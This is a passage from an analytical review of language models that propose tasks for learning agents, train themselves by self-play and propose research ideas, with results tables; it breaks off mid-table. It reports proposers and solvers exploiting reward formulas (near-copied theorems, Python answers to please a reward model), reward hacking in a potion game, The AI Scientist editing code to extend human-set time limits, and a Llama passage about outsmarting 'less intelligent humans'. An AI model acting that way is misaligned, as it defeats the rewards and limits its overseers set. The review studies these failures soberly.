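Zhang and colleagues tested the idea in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. They chose 15 tasks as interesting, then added 90 "boring" ones that required repeating them a set number of times, such as collecting seven pieces of wood, and 1,023 impossible ones. They trained an agent by reinforcement learning. One version chose tasks by learning progress but gave tasks that GPT-3 labelled boring a thousandth of their usual weight. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs, counting a task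 as learned at a success rate of 20%.

| How the agent chose tasks | Learned, of all 105 possible tasks | Learned, of the 15 interesting tasks |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 |
| By learning progress, with GPT-3's filter | 82 | 14 |

The filter helped even on the full set of tasks, though it marked most of them as ones to ignore. But Zhang and colleagues had decided themselves which tasks were boring, and their prompt gave GPT-3 examples of how to choose. To do well, GPT-3 had to treat collecting seven pieces of wood as much like collecting one. This ability is useful, and it also worked when the boring tasks were combinations or rewordings of the interesting ones. It is still much narrower than a general sense of what people find interesting, and nobody outside the team rated the tasks.

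In a second experiment, GPT-4 invented tasks for a simulated kitchen and wrote the code to check them. The agent learned 13 tasks this way, compared with 2 when it practised randomly generated tasks selected by learning progress and none when it practised random tasks with equal probability. The random tasks were often long and odd, such as picking up and breaking an egg, then putting a potato in the sink and slicing the bread. GPT-4 suggested tasks such as picking up a knife. Its advantage may have come from proposing short, sensible tasks, whether or not they were interesting.

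Zhang and colleagues expect the approach to fail if a model is trained to produce tasks that pass the filter. The model would probably learn to exploit the filter's flaws, and the filter would stop being a good guide. They suggest correcting the filter with regular human feedback.

### Models that also write the world

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to program tasks as well as propose them. The learner is a simulated wheeled robot that can move, turn and jump. The model reads a few similar tasks from an archive of past successes and failures, proposes a new one, and writes a program that creates the surroundings, the reward function for training and a separate success check. Given another prompt, the model compares the result with the closest tasks in the archive and discards it if it isn't interestingly new. If the robot can't learn a task, the model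 revises the program, for instance by simplifying the world, and records the task as a failure if the robot still can't learn it.

In one run, the robot learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments. The model then proposed a bridge with both, which the robot also learned to cross. After the robot failed to push a box on a moving platform, the model left pushing out of later platform tasks. The robot learned 16 tasks in that run and failed at 6, and the filter rejected only one proposed task.

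Judging success was harder. Faldor and colleagues asked 50 people whether the robot had completed its tasks, and their answers matched the automatic check 72.7% of the time. The people did not rate how interesting the tasks were.

Without its archive, or without the instructions and filter for interestingness, the system produced a narrower range of tasks. It also scored lower on a count of tasks that were new, solvable and interesting, but a language model both chooses the tasks and judges whether they are interesting. The narrower range is better evidence because Faldor and colleagues measured it from the embeddings of the tasks, although tasks that no person would care about can also add variety.

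### Adding sight and training

Voyager's prompt discouraged building tasks because its critic could not see the results. *VoyagerVision* (Smyth and Suglia, 2025) replaced GPT-4 with GPT-4o, which used screenshots to propose tasks, write code and judge success. It also removed the lines in the prompt that discouraged building, and added encouragement to build and an instruction to collect 16 blocks of dirt first as scaffolding. The agent then built an average of 2.75 different structures in 50 rounds. Screenshots made it possible to check the structures, but the changes to the prompt may also have contributed to this result.

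In a separate test, Smyth and Suglia set the tasks themselves, from a simple pole to a working portal. The agent succeeded in 12 of 25 attempts on flat ground and 6 of 25 in ordinary terrain. The critic accepted two unfinished pyramids. The newer model, GPT-4o, was also slower at Voyager's original work. Without screenshots, the agent needed 19 rounds to make a stone pickaxe, compared with 11 in the original, and adding screenshots didn't close the gap. Smyth and Suglia suspect that the prompts suited the older model better.

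*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) went further by training the agent on the tasks. The agent is a version of Google's Gemini model that plays 3D games as a person would, using the screen image, a keyboard and a mouse. A second Gemini model sets a task that the agent can probably achieve from its current situation. A third scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, where 50 or more counts as success and the score also reflects how directly the agent approached the task. The team adjusted the scoring instructions until the scores agreed with people's preferences between pairs of attempts. The agent then trains on its own scored attempts, whereas Voyager could only store programs.

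The SIMA Team tried this in ASKA, a Viking survival game that the agent had not trained on. They began with a fixed list of tasks, including gathering berries and sleeping in a shelter, so that they could study the scoring and training separately from the choice of tasks. The agent improved with each round of training until it scored above 50 on the whole list, and on some tasks it beat recordings of human players. This is good evidence that an agent can learn from a model's scores, but it doesn't show whether Gemini picks good tasks.

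The team can feed test results back to the task setter so that it concentrates on weak skills, instead of relying on Gemini's estimate of which tasks are worthwhile. They suggest that the task setter could also track which tasks bring learning progress.

### Do models choose goals as people do?

Molinaro and colleagues tested the assumption more directly by comparing the goals of people and models in the same game. The player is an alchemist's apprentice who can brew six potions. Each potion needs two or four ingredients in a particular order, and the player has to find the recipe by trial and error. Some potions are ingredients in others, so knowing one recipe can help the player find another.

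The study's 175 participants made 12 practice attempts at assigned potions, then 144 attempts at potions they chose freely. Afterward they took a test on every potion, plus two new ones whose recipes a player could work out from the others. They didn't know about the test beforehand and earned nothing extra for learning recipes, so any effort to learn them all was largely their own idea.

Five models each played a text version 50 times. One, Centaur, had special training on data from psychology experiments. The results below are averages, and the test column excludes the two new potions.

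| Player | Success when choosing freely | Success in the surprise test | Chose the same potion again | Chose a two-ingredient potion | Entropy of choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 54% | 61% | 1.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% | 62% | 1.51 |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% | 93% | 0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% | 62% | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% | 88% | 0.20 |
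| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 35% | 63% | 1.41 |

Entropy measures how evenly a player spreads its choices. If p_i is the share of choices that go to potion i, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

The entropy of a player's choices is 0 if the player always picks the same potion and ln 6, or about 1.79, if the player picks all six equally often. People came close to the maximum, while GPT-5 scored 0.12, which means it almost always picked the same potion.

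GPT-5 typically found the recipe for an easy potion and then brewed it over and over. That explains both its high success rate and its poor test result, since a player who knows one recipe out of six would be expected to score about 17%. Qwen3 did much the same. Claude also stuck to one potion, but usually without finding the recipe. In every run, the potion it chose most often was the first on the list.

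Claude chose two-ingredient potions 62% of the time, and people did so 61% of the time, but these similar averages came from different patterns of choice. Most of Claude's runs were nearly all easy, two-ingredient potions or nearly all hard ones, depending on which potion came first, while people mixed the two. Four of the six potions in the paper's sample game need two ingredients, so random choice would give 67%. People's 61% therefore doesn't suggest a preference for easy goals.

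Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception. It repeated potions about as often as people did, learned nearly every recipe and, like people, sometimes went through all six in a regular cycle. But it varied its choices slightly less than people did and rarely used their most common method of finding a recipe, which was to try the ingredients in the order they appeared on the screen. Every model, including Gemini, differed more from the person most like it than people typically differed from one another.

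Molinaro and colleagues tried several ways to make the models more human:

- **Reasoning step by step** made all three models they tried it on more successful. Qwen3's entropy rose from 0.20 to 0.73, but GPT-5 became even more repetitive, with an entropy of 0.04. Gemini repeated itself less than people did.
- **Playing a student.** Told to act as a university student in a psychology study, GPT-5 and Qwen3 barely changed. Gemini overshot, and cycled through the potions about ten times per game, compared with twice for people.
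- **Changing the story** to acrobatic moves or invented words left the overall pattern in place, though Claude succeeded far more often with the acrobatics.
- **Using the same screen as people.** GPT-5.4, a later model that can operate a web page, played the original visual game. It chose the same potion again 84% of the time, often without having found the recipe.

In a separate fishing game, players had to decide when to give up on one catch and switch to another. People tend to persist too long and catch fewer fish as a result, so matching them is not a sign of good play. Gemini and Qwen3 persisted about as much as people, GPT-5 persisted more, and Centaur gave up too soon. Claude switched in only 10 of its 40 runs, and only once in each.

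The potion game has limits as a test of systems like Voyager. It offers six fixed goals, so it can't show what goals a model would invent. Molinaro and colleagues describe GPT-5's repetition as reward hacking, which means collecting positive feedback without doing what the feedback was meant to encourage. But the instructions never asked players to learn every recipe, and a player who thinks the point is to fill flasks has good reason to repeat a recipe that works. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning in the main experiment.

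The larger difference is that GPT-4 in Voyager was told to find new and diverse things and given a list of what the player had already done, while the models in the potion game had no such instructions. The potion game results are strong evidence against assuming that a model without such instructions will choose goals as people do. They are much weaker evidence about a model with a prompt like Voyager's, or about OMNI, where the model judges tasks for another learner. Researchers could test OMNI's assumption directly by asking people and models to rate the same candidate tasks for a learner whose abilities they both know.

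## Training a model on tasks it writes itself

Voyager stored what it learned outside its underlying model, GPT-4, and some newer systems do the same. In *Daedalus*, Edy, Conti and colleagues (2026) had one agent invent tasks in simulated environments and another attempt them. After each failure, a third agent wrote a piece of advice, and the system kept the advice only if the second agent then succeeded three times in a row with it in the prompt. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated phone and web apps, this advice raised the agent's success rate from 44.3% to 60.2%, and deleting the advice would undo the improvement.

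Training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes, so the effects remain when the prompt and the files are gone. SIMA 2 trained an agent on tasks set by another model, but only the agent learned from the attempts. In the systems described next, the model that writes the tasks also receives a reward for them, and most of these systems train it to write tasks that earn more reward.

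### One model in two roles

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a single language model act as both proposer and solver. Its tasks concern short Python programs. One program in the paper sorts a list of n numbers, multiplies the first by n, the second by n − 1 and so on, and adds up the results, so the input [1, 2, 3, 4] gives 20. A program like this can supply three types of task:

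- In deduction, the solver sees the program and the input, and predicts the output.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output, and looks for an input that fits. Any such input counts, so [4, 3, 2, 1] is correct and so is [20].
- In induction, it sees a few inputs with their outputs and a hint, and writes a program that must also work on pairs it hasn't seen.

A round of training has six steps.

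1. The software shows the model up to six earlier tasks and asks for one that differs from them. For deduction and abduction, the model writes a program and an input. For induction, it receives a stored program and writes several inputs and a hint.
2. Python runs the program. The software rejects the task if the program crashes, returns nothing or uses a forbidden module, such as those for random numbers, dates and system settings. It also runs the program twice and rejects it if the results differ.
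3. The output that Python computed goes into the answer key. The proposer doesn't have to work it out, and so can't get it wrong.
4. The model attempts the task eight times as solver. The share of successes determines the proposer's reward.
5. The model answers a batch of tasks as solver, and Python checks the answers. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one costs 0.5 and a badly formatted one costs 1. An invalid proposal in step 2 also costs 1.
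6. The software updates the model's weights using the rewards from both roles.

Leaving out the penalties, training looks for the weights θ that maximise

J(θ) = E[r_propose + λ r_solve]

where E is the average over proposed tasks and attempts, and λ sets how much solving counts relative to proposing.

Zhao and colleagues supplied only one example task, a function that returns its input unchanged. The "zero" in the name refers to this lack of training problems. But the model had already learned from a great deal of human text and code, and people wrote the proposer's prompts, in which they asked for programs that demand "deep algorithmic reasoning" and described each task as an I.Q. test.

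### How much the model gained

Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on coding and maths problems that people had written. Their best model with 7 billion parameters (weights) was built from Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, which specialises in code. Training raised its average score from 40.2 to 50.4 out of 100. Its coding score rose from 56.6 to 61.6 and its maths score from 23.9 to 39.1, although the model had practised only on programs. The best rival model of the same size had trained on 57,000 curated problems and averaged 48.6. On maths alone, three of the four rival models trained on curated maths data were ahead, with scores between 41.6 and 45.8.

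Gains rose with model size, from 5.7 points for a coding model with 3 billion parameters to 13.2 for one with 14 billion. A Llama model from Meta gained 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from training on human-made problems.

To find out which parts of the method mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time, using the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B.

| Version | Coding | Maths | Average |
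|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Deduction tasks only | 54.6 | 32.0 | 43.3 |
| No induction tasks | 54.2 | 33.3 | 43.8 |
| Proposer sees no earlier tasks | 54.4 | 33.1 | 43.8 |
| No training for the proposer's role | 54.8 | 36.0 | 45.4 |
| Full method | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |

Without a reward for proposing tasks, the model still gained 5.6 points, compared with 7.0 for the full method. Most of the benefit therefore came from practising on tasks the model could write when prompted, and a fifth came from training it to propose better ones. The proposer still changed somewhat in the version without the reward, because it shares its weights with the solver. Zhao and colleagues accept that proposer training "may not be the most critical factor for now". The table has no error bars, so the 1.4-point difference could be partly due to chance.

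### Rewards for difficulty

The proposer's reward depends on the solve rate s, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

r_propose = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and 0 otherwise

The table works this out for eight attempts and compares it with two alternatives.

| Reward | 0 successes | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | 0 | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |
| s(1 − s) | 0 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0 |
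| Purely adversarial, 1 − s | 1 | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues describe their reward as favouring moderate difficulty, but the formula gives the most to a task that the solver manages once in eight attempts. In practice, the proposer can't aim that precisely. If a task's true solve rate is s, there is a chance of (1 − s)^8 that all eight attempts fail and the proposer gets nothing, so its average reward is

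1 − s − (1 − s)^8

which is highest when s is about 0.26. With 32 attempts instead of eight, the best solve rate would be about 0.11. The number of attempts looks like a detail of measurement, but it also determines how hard the tasks should be.

The reward s(1 − s) is highest when s is one half, however many attempts there are. It equals the variance of a pass-or-fail result, so it favours tasks on which the solver's attempts differ most. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) describes a similar reward in Self-play SWE-RL, which trains a model to insert bugs into software and repair them. The reward for inserting a bug is highest when about half of the repair attempts succeed.

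Both rewards have the same coin-toss problem as learning agents that prefer goals of intermediate difficulty. If a program returns True or False after a calculation too long for the solver to follow, the solver can only guess and will be right about half the time. The proposer then earns about 0.5 under Absolute Zero's formula and nearly the maximum under s(1 − s).

The purely adversarial reward differs from Absolute Zero's only when the solver never succeeds, which is when the adversarial reward for the proposer is highest. OpenAI's Alice had this kind of reward too, but it could not set impossible goals because it had to reach each one itself. A language model can write down an impossible request without having to complete it first.

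### Impossible and meaningless requests

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tried the adversarial reward on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model. The tasks were general requests whose answers no program can check. The proposer wrote a request, the solver wrote several answers, and a reward model (a separate model that predicts which answers people would prefer) scored them. The proposer's reward was the negative of the average score.

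The requests became harder, though not always in a useful way. After 1,000 rounds, one was for a working submarine that could reach a depth of 100 metres on a single 12-litre scuba tank. The solver wrote that this was "highly challenging, if not impossible" but sketched a design anyway. It also stated that the pressure at that depth is about 1,000 times that at sea level, when it is actually about 11 times.

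Kuba and colleagues used two remedies. The first, a standard penalty for drifting too far from the original model's way of writing, discouraged the proposer from producing meaningless strings of words. In some experiments this wasn't enough, and the game still descended into "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the solver often learned to answer most requests in Python, whatever the question, because those answers scored well. The second remedy was to have the original model rate each exchange from 0 to 7 for clarity and helpfulness, and to add the rating to both roles' rewards. After that, they found they could continue training more or less indefinitely.

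They tested each trained model on the 805 requests in AlpacaEval, with GPT-4o comparing its answers to the original model's. Because ties count separately, the original model would beat itself about a third of the time. The purely adversarial version won 40.1% of the comparisons and the version with ratings won 40.6%, a difference of about four requests. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on human-written requests won 40.9%.

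The ratings made more difference when self-play started from the model already trained on human-written requests. The adversarial version lowered that model's win rate from 40.9% to 40.0%, while the version with ratings raised it to 43.1%. The increase is a net gain of about 18 requests, about 14 of them from Vicuna, a group of 80 open-ended conversational questions. The model got worse on another group, modelled on typical chatbot requests.

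### No answer key

A reward model predicts what people will like, which is a poor substitute for knowing the right answer. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) instead bases rewards on agreement among the solver's own answers. The proposer receives only a topic, such as three-digit arithmetic, and writes a question. The solver answers it four times, and the most common answer counts as correct. The proposer's reward is 1 if some but not all of the answers agree, and 0 if all four match or all four differ.

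The weakness is that the solver's attempts can agree on a wrong answer. In one sample from the paper, the question is 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111, which equals about 235.69. The solver works out the division as 3.69, drops the fraction and answers 235. If most of its attempts did the same, training would reward the error and penalise the correct answer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot correct a consistent mistake.

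For programming questions, the proposer also writes five unit tests, which are sample inputs with the outputs a correct program should give. The solver's reward is the share of tests its program passes, and the proposer gets a reward of 1 if the program passes some but not all. If one of the five tests is wrong, a correct program passes only the other four, and the proposer still gets a reward of 1. Absolute Zero avoids this problem by having Python compute the outputs.

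The method nevertheless improved results on all three tests, using models with 3 billion parameters.

| Test | Before training | Reward for format only | Proposer not trained | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit multiplication | 79.1% | 82.6% | 93.4% | 94.8% |
| Linear equations | 44.0% | 55.3% | 56.3% | 60.0% |
| Codeforces programming problems | 32.0% | not tested | 34.3% | 39.1% |

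The second column of results comes from a check on whether the solver had only learned to format its answers correctly. On linear equations, a reward for correct formatting accounted for 11 of the 16 points gained. On multiplication it accounted for much less, so most of that improvement seems to be in arithmetic. The figures for trained models are also somewhat inflated, because Chen and colleagues averaged the best test score from each of three 100-step training runs.

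The results in the third column are similar to those of Zhao and colleagues. With an untrained proposer, the solver still made most of the gain on the two maths tests, but only about a third of it in programming. The solver learned less from a set of 6,400 arithmetic questions that the model wrote before training, in batches of 16, than from questions it wrote one at a time during training. The earlier set was also less varied.

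### Hard tasks that teach little

Two tasks can have the same solve rate but very different value as practice. A solver might fail half the time on both a puzzle about reversing text and one about prime factors, but the second is more likely to help it with maths. One direct way to measure this value is to train a copy of the solver on a group of tasks and see whether it improves on problems that matter. A method called SOAR does this, but it requires many extra training runs.

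*CompassPlay* (2026) estimates the improvement from gradients. A gradient describes how the solver's error on an example changes as its weights change, and training uses it to decide which way to adjust them. Let g be the gradient for a proposed task with a verified solution, and g_ref the gradient for a set of reference problems. A small training step of size η on the task lowers the error on the reference problems by about

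η⟨g, g_ref⟩

where the brackets stand for the inner product, which is large when both gradients are large and point the same way. The proposer's reward keeps only the direction:

cos(g, g_ref) = ⟨g, g_ref⟩ / (‖g‖ ‖g_ref‖)

This value is 1 if practising the task would change the weights in exactly the direction that helps with the reference problems, and −1 if it would change them in the opposite direction. The reward still applies only to tasks that the solver solves in some attempts but not others. It resembles learning progress, but it predicts the improvement from practising a task, whereas CURIOUS measured the improvement afterwards.

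*CompassPlay* tests this on Absolute Zero's coding tasks with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The reference set is 32 maths problems with human-approved solutions, which the proposer never sees. The trained versions differ only in whether and how they reward the proposer.

| Version | Coding | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.6 | 40.5 |
| No reward for proposing (one run) | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| Absolute Zero's difficulty reward (three runs) | 56.9 | 47.7 |
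| Gradient reward (three runs) | 58.4 | 50.4 |

Training with the gradient reward gave scores 1.5 points higher in coding and 2.65 points higher in maths than training with the difficulty reward. The maths scores varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points for the gradient reward. The gradient reward also takes more computing time per step. When both versions had used about 69 hours of processor time, its advantage was 1.0 point in coding and 0.7 in maths. The difficulty reward did no better in maths than giving no reward for proposing tasks, which again suggests that much of the benefit comes from practice itself.

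The same paper also tries the method on theorem proving in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The proposer sees a theorem that the solver has already proved and writes a related one, with the proof of the original theorem serving as the reference. This was a mistake because the surest way to match the reference gradient is to submit the same theorem again. By round 75, 96% of the eligible proposals were near-copies of the theorem in the prompt, and many differed from it only in the names.

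To fix this, *CompassPlay* multiplies the reward by 1 − J, where J measures the overlap in wording between the new theorem and the original. From round 60 on, the copying rate stayed below 0.5%. The gain was mainly in speed. The solver proved as many theorems in 93 rounds as the version with the difficulty reward did in 150, and used 40% less processor time. By round 150, it had proved 2,031 of the 3,323 target theorems, compared with 2,010 for the difficulty version, based on one run of each.

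Scoring features of the task itself takes less compute. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) does this for mathematical optimisation problems. Its proposer's reward multiplies three scores: one for a valid problem, one for code that reproduces a standard solver program's answer, and one for structure that makes the problem useful practice. The method updates its criteria for useful structure using recent problems of medium difficulty. This reward outperformed one based on the solve rate.

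### Checking tasks that change the world

A Python program gives the same output every time, so its output is easy to check. An agent that uses apps or moves around a house changes its surroundings as it goes, so a model that proposes tasks after seeing only the starting situation can't know which ones are possible. It also has no answer key to check results against.

*Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) solves this by having the proposer do each task first, much as Alice did. The proposer explores the environment, announces a task and carries it out. As it works, it names subtasks it has completed. The software saves the state of the environment each time it names one, and again at the end. The software then resets the environment and gives the solver only the task description. The solver succeeds if its actions produce the same changes as the proposer's.

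The saved states also give the solver credit for partial success. The training method compares a group of attempts at the same task, so it learns nothing if they all get the same score. With G attempts and a chance p of success on each, the probability of this under a pass-or-fail reward is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a task, eight attempts will all fail about 66% of the time. Liu and colleagues therefore score each failed attempt by the share of subtasks it completed, so that failed attempts can receive different scores.

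The proposer's reward for difficulty is 1 − |2s − 1|, where s is the solve rate, so it is highest when s is one half. The proposer also gets a bonus for each subtask and for each type of action it uses. Because these bonuses could encourage padding, the software rejects tasks with redundant subtasks. Liu and colleagues found that a larger share of the proposer's actions in AppWorld contributed to the final task with the subtask scheme than without it.

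They tested the method in a simulated household (ALFWorld), a simulated science lab (ScienceWorld) and AppWorld. The figures are success rates for a 4-billion-parameter model in the first two and a 30-billion-parameter model in AppWorld.

| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 7.0% | 25.2% |
| Self-Challenging, the best earlier self-play method tested | 66.4% | 35.7% | 51.9% |
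| Explorer-Zero | 85.1% | 42.9% | 59.7% |
| Human-made tasks | 95.7% | 49.6% | 62.7% |
| Explorer-Zero, then human-made tasks | 98.6% | 63.3% | 69.2% |

Training on human-made tasks still worked better than training on self-made ones, though only by 3 points in AppWorld. Combining the two worked best, but it also took 200 more training steps than using human-made tasks alone.

Simpler versions of the method show how much the checks contributed. In ScienceWorld, the solver scored 4.8%, below where it started, when the proposer wrote tasks without trying them and the solver's most common result served as the answer key. Having the proposer carry out its tasks first raised the score to 24.7%, and adding subtasks raised it to 42.9%. Liu and colleagues point out that all of these checks measure whether the solver completed a task, not whether the task was safe or appropriate.

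### A passage about outsmarting humans

Absolute Zero had no such check either. Zhao and colleagues printed a passage that their Llama-3.1-8B version wrote at training step 132, in the reasoning before it proposed a task, and it became one of the more widely noticed passages in this line of research. It describes a plan to design an "absolutely ludicrous and convoluted Python function" whose output would be extremely hard to deduce. The stated aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans", and the model added that this was "for the brains behind the future".

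Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and report several instances of worrying reasoning by the Llama model. They conclude that self-play reduces the need for people to write tasks but still requires oversight, and they acknowledge that their work did not address how to manage such systems safely.

The passage is less strange when read alongside the prompt. People had told the model to write a difficult puzzle for a "test subject" as an I.Q. test, and the reward was highest for puzzles that the solver usually failed, so "outsmart" fairly describes the task. The prompt doesn't mention less intelligent humans, but a small model trained on a lot of science fiction could easily add them.

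One printed passage shows that a model can write such things during self-play without being asked, and that nothing in the training loop would catch it. The software checked the format of the response and the program, but not the content of the reasoning. If the task earned a good reward, the update would also have made the words leading up to it more likely. The paper doesn't print the reward with the passage, so it is unclear whether this happened.

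The passage can't show that the model had a lasting goal of outsmarting people, or that self-play caused the remark. To test this, researchers would need to give the same prompt to the original Llama model many times and compare how often similar remarks appear before, during and after training. They could also remove the I.Q. test from the prompt, and check whether the trained model treats people differently in unrelated tasks. Without such comparisons, the passage is only weak evidence about proposers' goals, though it is a good reason to monitor their reasoning.

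### What the proposer is trained to want

The Lean experiments give much better evidence on that point. Two of the proposers started as the same model and learned from the same kind of prompt, but under different rewards. Fewer than 1% of eligible proposals were near-copies by round 40 under the difficulty reward, while nearly all were by round 75 under the gradient reward. Copies scored well under the gradient reward's formula, although its designers wanted the opposite.

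A proposer is trained to propose tasks that score well under a formula people chose. (Whether varied training of this sort makes models seek reward more generally is a separate question.) The formula can leave the subject of the tasks unrestricted. Absolute Zero's reward depends on the solve rate and has no term for topic. Its proposer wrote programs that manipulated text, searched lists for runs of numbers with a given sum and calculated the area of a triangle. A task on almost any subject could have earned the same reward, so the choice of these subjects came from the prompt, the earlier tasks and what the model had learned before self-play began.

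## AI systems that propose research questions

Systems that propose research questions rely on a model or a person to judge which proposals to pursue, because no program can check whether a question is worth asking. Its worth may not be clear until months of work are over, whereas Python can check the answer to a practice problem in a fraction of a second.

The AI Scientist, one of the best-known of these systems, generates an idea in machine learning, runs the experiments and writes a paper. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions. One starts from a template, a small working program that people supply, and the other writes its code from scratch.

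### The AI Scientist's idea stage

The template version produces ideas in a loop.

1. A system prompt casts the model as "an ambitious AI PhD student" who wants to publish a significant paper.
2. A second prompt contains a description of the topic, the template's code and an archive of all the ideas so far. It asks for the next "impactful and creative idea" that the model can test with this code and no extra data. People put one or two simple ideas in the archive to begin with, such as changing the batch size, and the model adds 50 more.
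3. The model explains its idea, outlines an experiment and rates the idea from 1 to 10 for interestingness, feasibility and novelty. It has three rounds in which to revise.
4. A new prompt tells the model to be "a harsh critic for novelty". Over up to ten rounds, the model searches Semantic Scholar, a database of scientific papers, and reads the abstracts of the top results. The system discards an idea if the model finds a paper that overlaps with it significantly.
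5. The title and plan of a surviving idea go to a coding assistant, which can run up to five experiments and gets four attempts to repair one that crashes.

Like Voyager's list of completed tasks, the archive gives the model something to differ from. The ratings are less useful. Yamada and colleagues print the ideas from a run about grokking, in which a network suddenly does well on new examples long after it has learned its training examples. Of the model's first 16 ideas, 14 got a 9 for interestingness and the other two got an 8. All 16 passed the novelty check, but most follow one pattern, in which the model changes a single ingredient, such as the optimiser or the starting weights, and measures how long grokking takes.

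Whether an idea became a paper depended heavily on whether the model could complete the coding and typesetting. Across three templates, Claude Sonnet 3.5 produced papers for 81 of 154 ideas and GPT-4o for 43 of 154.

The template-free version prompts the model for proposals that resemble "exciting grant proposals" and that an academic lab could afford. The model must search the literature at least once before it settles on an idea, and it writes a hypothesis, a plan and a list of risks, with no numerical ratings. Right after the idea stage, it also chooses the measures of success. The experiments move from tuning to the main research once the code beats a baseline on those measures, so the model partly sets the standard for its own success. When experiments ran past human-set time limits, The AI Scientist sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limits.

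### How 161 ideas became three papers

Yamada and colleagues submitted three papers from the template-free version to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The workshop was about failures and disappointing results in deep learning, and the researchers put that theme in the prompt. For one of the papers, they also steered the model towards practical fields such as agriculture and public health, downloaded some datasets themselves and picked an idea that suited one of the datasets. The table shows how many candidates people chose from at each stage.

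| Paper submitted | Ideas | Attempts at the experiments | Drafts of the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularisation | 25 | 8 | 24 |
| Label noise | the same 25 | 6 | 7 |
| Pest detection | 136 | 16 | 6 |

The workshop's reviewers gave the first paper an average score of 6.33, above the usual threshold for acceptance. The other two papers scored below the threshold. The workshop accepts about 70% of submissions, and the researchers judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. They withdrew the first paper, as they had planned to do with any AI-written paper.

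They argue that the filtering only saved money, because the system would have produced the same three papers anyway, among many worse ones. That is a fair answer to anyone who doubts that an AI could write such a paper. It doesn't show that the system has good judgement, because people picked the three ideas out of 161.

The successful paper's idea was also weak. The model proposed that a network would get better at recombining familiar parts if training penalised large changes in the input representation from one step to the next. The penalty didn't help, and Yamada and colleagues found no clear argument in the paper for why it should have. They also found that about 57% of the test examples had appeared in the training data. The workshop was about disappointing results, so a paper on a failed idea could still be accepted.

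Yamada and colleagues think the system lacks the "taste" experts use to judge whether a strange result is a bug or a discovery. But they report one encouraging case in which the system proposed an idea very similar to one that a human team later published in a physics journal, though the human team carried it out better.

### Ranking hypotheses for a scientist's goal

Google's Co-Scientist leaves more of the decisions to people. A scientist writes a research goal, and a group of agents built on Gemini proposes hypotheses for it. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament that ranks the hypotheses. Each new hypothesis starts with a rating of 1200 on the Elo scale used in chess. A ranking agent then compares the leading hypotheses in pairs through simulated scientific debates. Another agent measures how similar the hypotheses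 are, which helps the system arrange the matches and show scientists a varied selection.

In the standard Elo system, a competitor with rating R_A should beat one with rating R_B with probability

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Under Elo, a new hypothesis rated 1200 should beat one rated 1400 about 24% of the time. If it wins, its rating rises more than it would after beating one with the same rating. Elo measures only relative strength, so one hypothesis will come top even if all of them are poor. A high rating means that the model tends to pick the hypothesis as the winner in debates, which may have little to do with whether it is true.

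People set the goal, and the system produces an ordered list of suggestions for scientists to judge. Researchers have tested some of the suggestions in the laboratory, including existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) proposes describing such results carefully, by saying that the system generated candidates that later received support in cell experiments "in expert-guided settings".

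### Changing the sentences that set the area

Fujimura let the agent choose the specific question and reported every run. Developing the system took 13 runs, with changes to the instructions between them. Those runs give the most detailed record available of how an agent's research questions vary with its instructions.

The table sorts the candidate questions from each run by subject. It combines some of Fujimura's categories, and its "AI" category includes tools for AI agents and the practice of research.

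| Run | What the instructions set as the area | Model | AI | Computer systems or maths | Society | Study the agent chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | gpt-6-sol | 0 | 2 | 0 | Birthday problem |
| 2 | Computer science | gpt-6.1-sol | 0 | 2 | 0 | Caches |
| 3 | Computer science, with questions that could change someone's judgement | Opus 5.5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | Tracking on local-government websites |
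| 4 | Computer science, with "AI-era problems" welcome | Opus 5.5 | 13 | 1 | 2 | Editing tools for coding agents |
| 5 | As in run 4 | GPT-6 | 10 | 1 | 0 | Software for structured AI output |
| 6 | Computer science, for readers who are future AI research agents | Opus 5.5 | 18 | 1 | 0 | Whether AI agents check welcome results less |
| 7 | As in run 6 | Opus 5.5 | 15 | 2 | 1 | Errors in published AI test scores |
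| 8 | As in run 6 | gpt-6.1-sol | 4 | 11 | 0 | Reusing records of past training |
| 9 | Computer science, for researchers and practitioners | gpt-6.1-sol | 0 | 15 | 0 | Document retrieval |
| 10 | As in run 9 | gpt-6.1-sol | 3 | 12 | 0 | Caches for workflows |
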